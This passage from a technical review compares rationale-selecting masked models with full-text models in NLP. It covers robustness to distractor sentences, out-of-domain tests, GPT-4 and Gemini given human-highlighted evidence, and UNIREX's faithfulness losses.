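The rationale loss can take this into account by counting highlighted words more heavily. Suppose annotators highlight a certain kind of word 20% of the time. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the best selector gives it a probability of 0.2 and drops it. If each highlighted word counts five times, as in the best MultiRC model, the best probability is

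(5 × 0.2) / (5 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.56

and the selector keeps the word. Recall on MultiRC was 52.9% for the ordinary supervised mask and 82.5% for the best masked model. By the same estimate as before, the share of the text that the predictor could read rose from about a fifth to about a third. Some of the accuracy therefore came from loosening the constraint.

Complete human rationales can also mislead a model. BERT gave the wrong answer for 26% of the MultiRC texts when it saw only the rationale. It answered 27% of these correctly from the full text, so seeing only the rationale introduced an error in about 7% of all texts. In a FEVER example, the claim is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator's highlight leaves out the statement that the company has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The best tagged model selected that statement but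 still concluded that the text supported the claim, so a user would see the decisive evidence highlighted beside the wrong answer.

When BERT had also trained on human rationales, the pattern on e-SNLI reversed, and added words did more damage than missing ones. Label leakage would explain this. If a predictor has learned to label a pair neutral when only words in the second sentence are highlighted, one stray highlight in the first sentence removes that cue.

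### Distracting sentences at test time

Chen and colleagues tested whether predictors ignore irrelevant material, which accuracy on ordinary test texts can't show. They added a sentence to each test text that left the correct label unchanged. Random words and arbitrary Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points. Sentences that resembled the task's own text lowered scores the most. For example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" for the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", and "The tea looks horrible" to a positive review of a beer's appearance.

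All the models used BERT. One masked model followed Paranjape and colleagues, and another followed *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021), which finds the best-scoring mask within a fixed length limit. For the three datasets with rationales, Chen and colleagues also used the rationales to train the Paranjape model and the full-context model, which learned from them through an extra output layer.

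The table gives scores before and after adding an imitating sentence, averaged over placing it at the start and at the end. The scores are F1 for SQuAD, where the model extracts an answer from a passage, and accuracy for the other datasets. The second column gives the share of sentences or words that the masks keep.

| Dataset | Share kept | Full context | Full context, with rationales | Mask | Mask, with rationales | *SPECTRA* mask |
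|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 40% | 90.7 → 77.9 | 91.9 → 77.1 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 70.7 → 63.0 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 70% | 87.2 → 59.1 | 87.0 → 57.3 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 10% | 93.8 → 59.5 | – | 93.8 → 88.0 | – | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 15% | 99.5 → 79.3 | – | 94.0 → 59.3 | – | 94.5 → 51.3 |

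Chen and colleagues summarise these results by saying that masked models lost less than 10% in many cases, while full-context models lost 11% to 27%. The individual results vary more. Full-context models lost between 7.5 and 34.3 points, and on hotel reviews both masked models lost more than the full-context one.

A smaller drop in score also doesn't always mean a higher final score. With the distractor present, the Paranjape masked model clearly outscored the full-context model on FEVER and beer reviews. The two scored almost the same on MultiRC. On SQuAD the full-context model still scored 2.6 points higher, because the masked model had started ten points lower. The SQuAD masks also kept 70% of the sentences, so they were unlikely to exclude the added one.

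### How often the selector picked the distractor

Rationale supervision made the masked model's score fall further when the distractor was added. Chen and colleagues put the increase in the loss at 4 to 10 points, while the table shows increases of 3.6 points on FEVER, 3.2 on MultiRC and 9.4 on SQuAD. Most of this increase came from higher scores on the original texts, an improvement that disappeared with the distractor. On SQuAD, supervision raised the original score from 77.1 to 86.5, but the score with the distractor stayed at 56.5. FEVER was the only dataset where supervision lowered the score with the distractor, by 1.2 points.

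The selections show how this happened. For FEVER texts that began with the distractor, Chen and colleagues sorted the results by whether the mask kept the human evidence, the distractor, both or neither.

| What the mask kept | Share of texts, no rationales in training | Accuracy (%) | Share of texts, with rationales | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and distractor | 34% | 83.3 | 77% | 85.5 |
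| Evidence only | 32% | 91.1 | 11% | 92.4 |
| Distractor only | 22% | 73.6 | 12% | 74.1 |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7 | under 1% | 68.0 |

Supervision raised the share of texts in which the selector found the evidence from 66% to 88%, but it also raised the share in which the selector kept the distractor from 56% to 88%. On MultiRC, agreement with human rationales rose from 15.8% to 36.1%, while the rate of selecting the distractor rose from 35.8% to 58.7%. The supervised FEVER mask kept both the evidence and the distractor in three-quarters of the texts, and accuracy on those texts was about seven points lower than on texts where it kept only the evidence. The two groups of texts may differ in difficulty, but the gap could account for much of the loss.

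Chen and colleagues suggest that the selector may overfit to the human rationales. In FEVER, annotators highlight sentences that bear on the claim, and the distractor reuses the claim's wording. A selector that has learned to pick sentences resembling the claim will therefore tend to pick the distractor. The fixed quota probably makes this more likely. In a ten-sentence passage the mask must keep four sentences, and if only one or two contain evidence, the distractor is a strong candidate for one of the remaining places.

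Word choice explains the poor results on hotel reviews. When Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the selector for hotel cleanliness picked the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" and "new". The beer selector picked "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea in only 20.5% of cases.

The distractor's position also mattered. On SQuAD, the F1 of the mask trained without rationales fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the distractor came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

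Chen and colleagues then trained the selectors to reject irrelevant text by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalising the selector for choosing them. After this training, the supervised FEVER mask kept the evidence and excluded the distractor in 63.5% of texts, up from 11.3%, even though the inserted sentences were unrelated to the claims. Accuracy with the distractor rose from 81.4% to 86.1% for the masked model, but only from 77.1% to 78.7% for the supervised full-context model given the same training. On MultiRC, the gains were 2.0 points with the mask and 0.8 without it.

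This is some of the most direct evidence that a selection constrains the predictor more when it controls the input. Both models learned to stop selecting irrelevant sentences, but this removed those sentences from the predictor's input only in the masked model.

### Masks outside the training domain

A mask might also fail on texts from a new source if the selector no longer picks out the evidence. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained masked models without human rationales and tested them on reviews from other sources. The model with the differentiable mask by Bastings and colleagues did not perform significantly differently from a full-text network of the same type in 9 of 12 cases. FRESH matched a full-text BERT in 5 of 12, and only with the two best methods of scoring words.

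With five runs per model, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. On average, the differentiable mask's F1 was 2.2 points below the full-text network's on new sources, compared with 2.6 points on the training source. The average gap therefore didn't grow on new sources, though it was large in some cases. After training on Yelp reviews, the mask scored 73.3 on IMDB film reviews and the full-text network scored 84.5. FRESH, using the scoring method that worked best overall, had an F1 of 59.3 when trained on Yelp and tested on short film reviews, against 86.8 for full-text BERT.

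### Human evidence with and without its context

A selector's mistakes affect all the comparisons so far. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, removed this source of error by giving the human-marked evidence directly to the language models GPT-4 (2023) and Gemini 1.5 (2024). The models received a few examples in the prompt and no further training. The table gives their accuracies in per cent on 300 texts per dataset, with GPT-4 first.

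| Dataset | Text only | Text and evidence | Evidence only | Text without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 / 89.2 | 88.7 / 88.5 | 82.7 / 79.7 | 66.3 / 66.6 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 84.3 / 82.0 | 94.7 / 94.7 | 90.7 / 89.0 | 63.3 / 58.7 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 77.7 / 70.3 | 81.3 / 83.2 | 91.7 / 90.1 | 53.3 / 56.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 / 76.7 | 90.7 / 88.0 | 92.0 / 89.3 | 72.1 / 69.8 |
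| HealthFC (health claims) | 73.3 / 78.7 | 94.7 / 85.7 | 85.0 / 86.3 | 67.7 / 68.7 |

Pointing out the evidence helped on every dataset except MultiRC, where the models apparently found it without help. Hiding the rest of the text then lowered accuracy by six to nine points on MultiRC and four to six on SciFact, even though annotators had chosen the text that remained. On Evidence Inference, hiding it made little difference. So the text outside human rationales can improve accuracy, depending on the dataset.

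The WikiAttack result is misleading. Annotators highlighted words only in comments they labelled as attacks, so a harmless comment becomes an empty text in the evidence-only condition. A model can then predict the label from whether the text is empty, and this leakage probably explains why accuracy was highest when the models received the least text.

On MultiRC, plain BERT did better when given only the human rationale, while GPT-4 and Gemini did worse without the context. This fits the idea that a mask helps a weaker model by removing distracting text, while a stronger model needs that help less and can use the context more. However, the experiments differ in other ways, since BERT was trained on thousands of MultiRC texts and GPT-4 and Gemini were given only a few examples.

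### Supervised masks and full-text models under the same tests

No study up to late 2026 appears to have used the same highlights to supervise both attention weights and selection masks in the same pretrained network, and then tested what the predictions depend on. Kamp and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically compared the different ways of learning from rationales across a wider range of tasks. Lehman and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same medical articles in 2019, and supervised attention gave better answers than their pipeline. But they used older networks and didn't test how changing the text affected the answers.

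The nearest modern comparison is *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021), which used the same pretrained network, BigBird, for all its models and five datasets with human rationales. It added rationale supervision to two masked models, FRESH and A2R, and compared them with several models that classify the full text. It scored each model on classification, agreement with human rationales, and faithfulness (measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency).

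The two supervised masks scored high on faithfulness and low on classification. One full-text model, which uses separate networks to classify the text and to learn to imitate the human highlights, had the best scores for classification and for agreement with the highlights, but the worst for faithfulness. Since the two networks share nothing, the second would highlight the same words however the first reached its decision.

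Chan and colleagues' preferred models add a connection through the loss. Let L be the label loss on a given text and h a margin. For "Acme made a dull film" with "dull" as the explanation, the two extra terms are:

- comprehensiveness term = max(0, L(whole text) − L("Acme made a film") + h)
- sufficiency term = max(0, L("dull") − L(whole text) + h)

The first term penalises a classifier that can still predict the label well without "dull", for instance from the studio name. The second penalises one that needs more than "dull". Models trained this way had moderate faithfulness scores and classification scores at or near the top. Like supervised attention, this training leaves the whole text visible, but its losses act on the prediction itself, so the classifier can't satisfy them just by changing its attention weights. The losses encourage the classifier to rely on the displayed words but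 don't force it to.

Chan and colleagues rescale each measure, giving the worst model 0 and the best 1, so a low classification score may reflect a small loss. For example, accuracies of 93.0%, 93.5% and 94.0% would become 0, 0.5 and 1. Both faithfulness measures use the whole text, which a masked predictor normally never receives, so its scores on them may partly reflect how it reacts to unfamiliar input.

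The ranking can also depend on the measure, because different definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).
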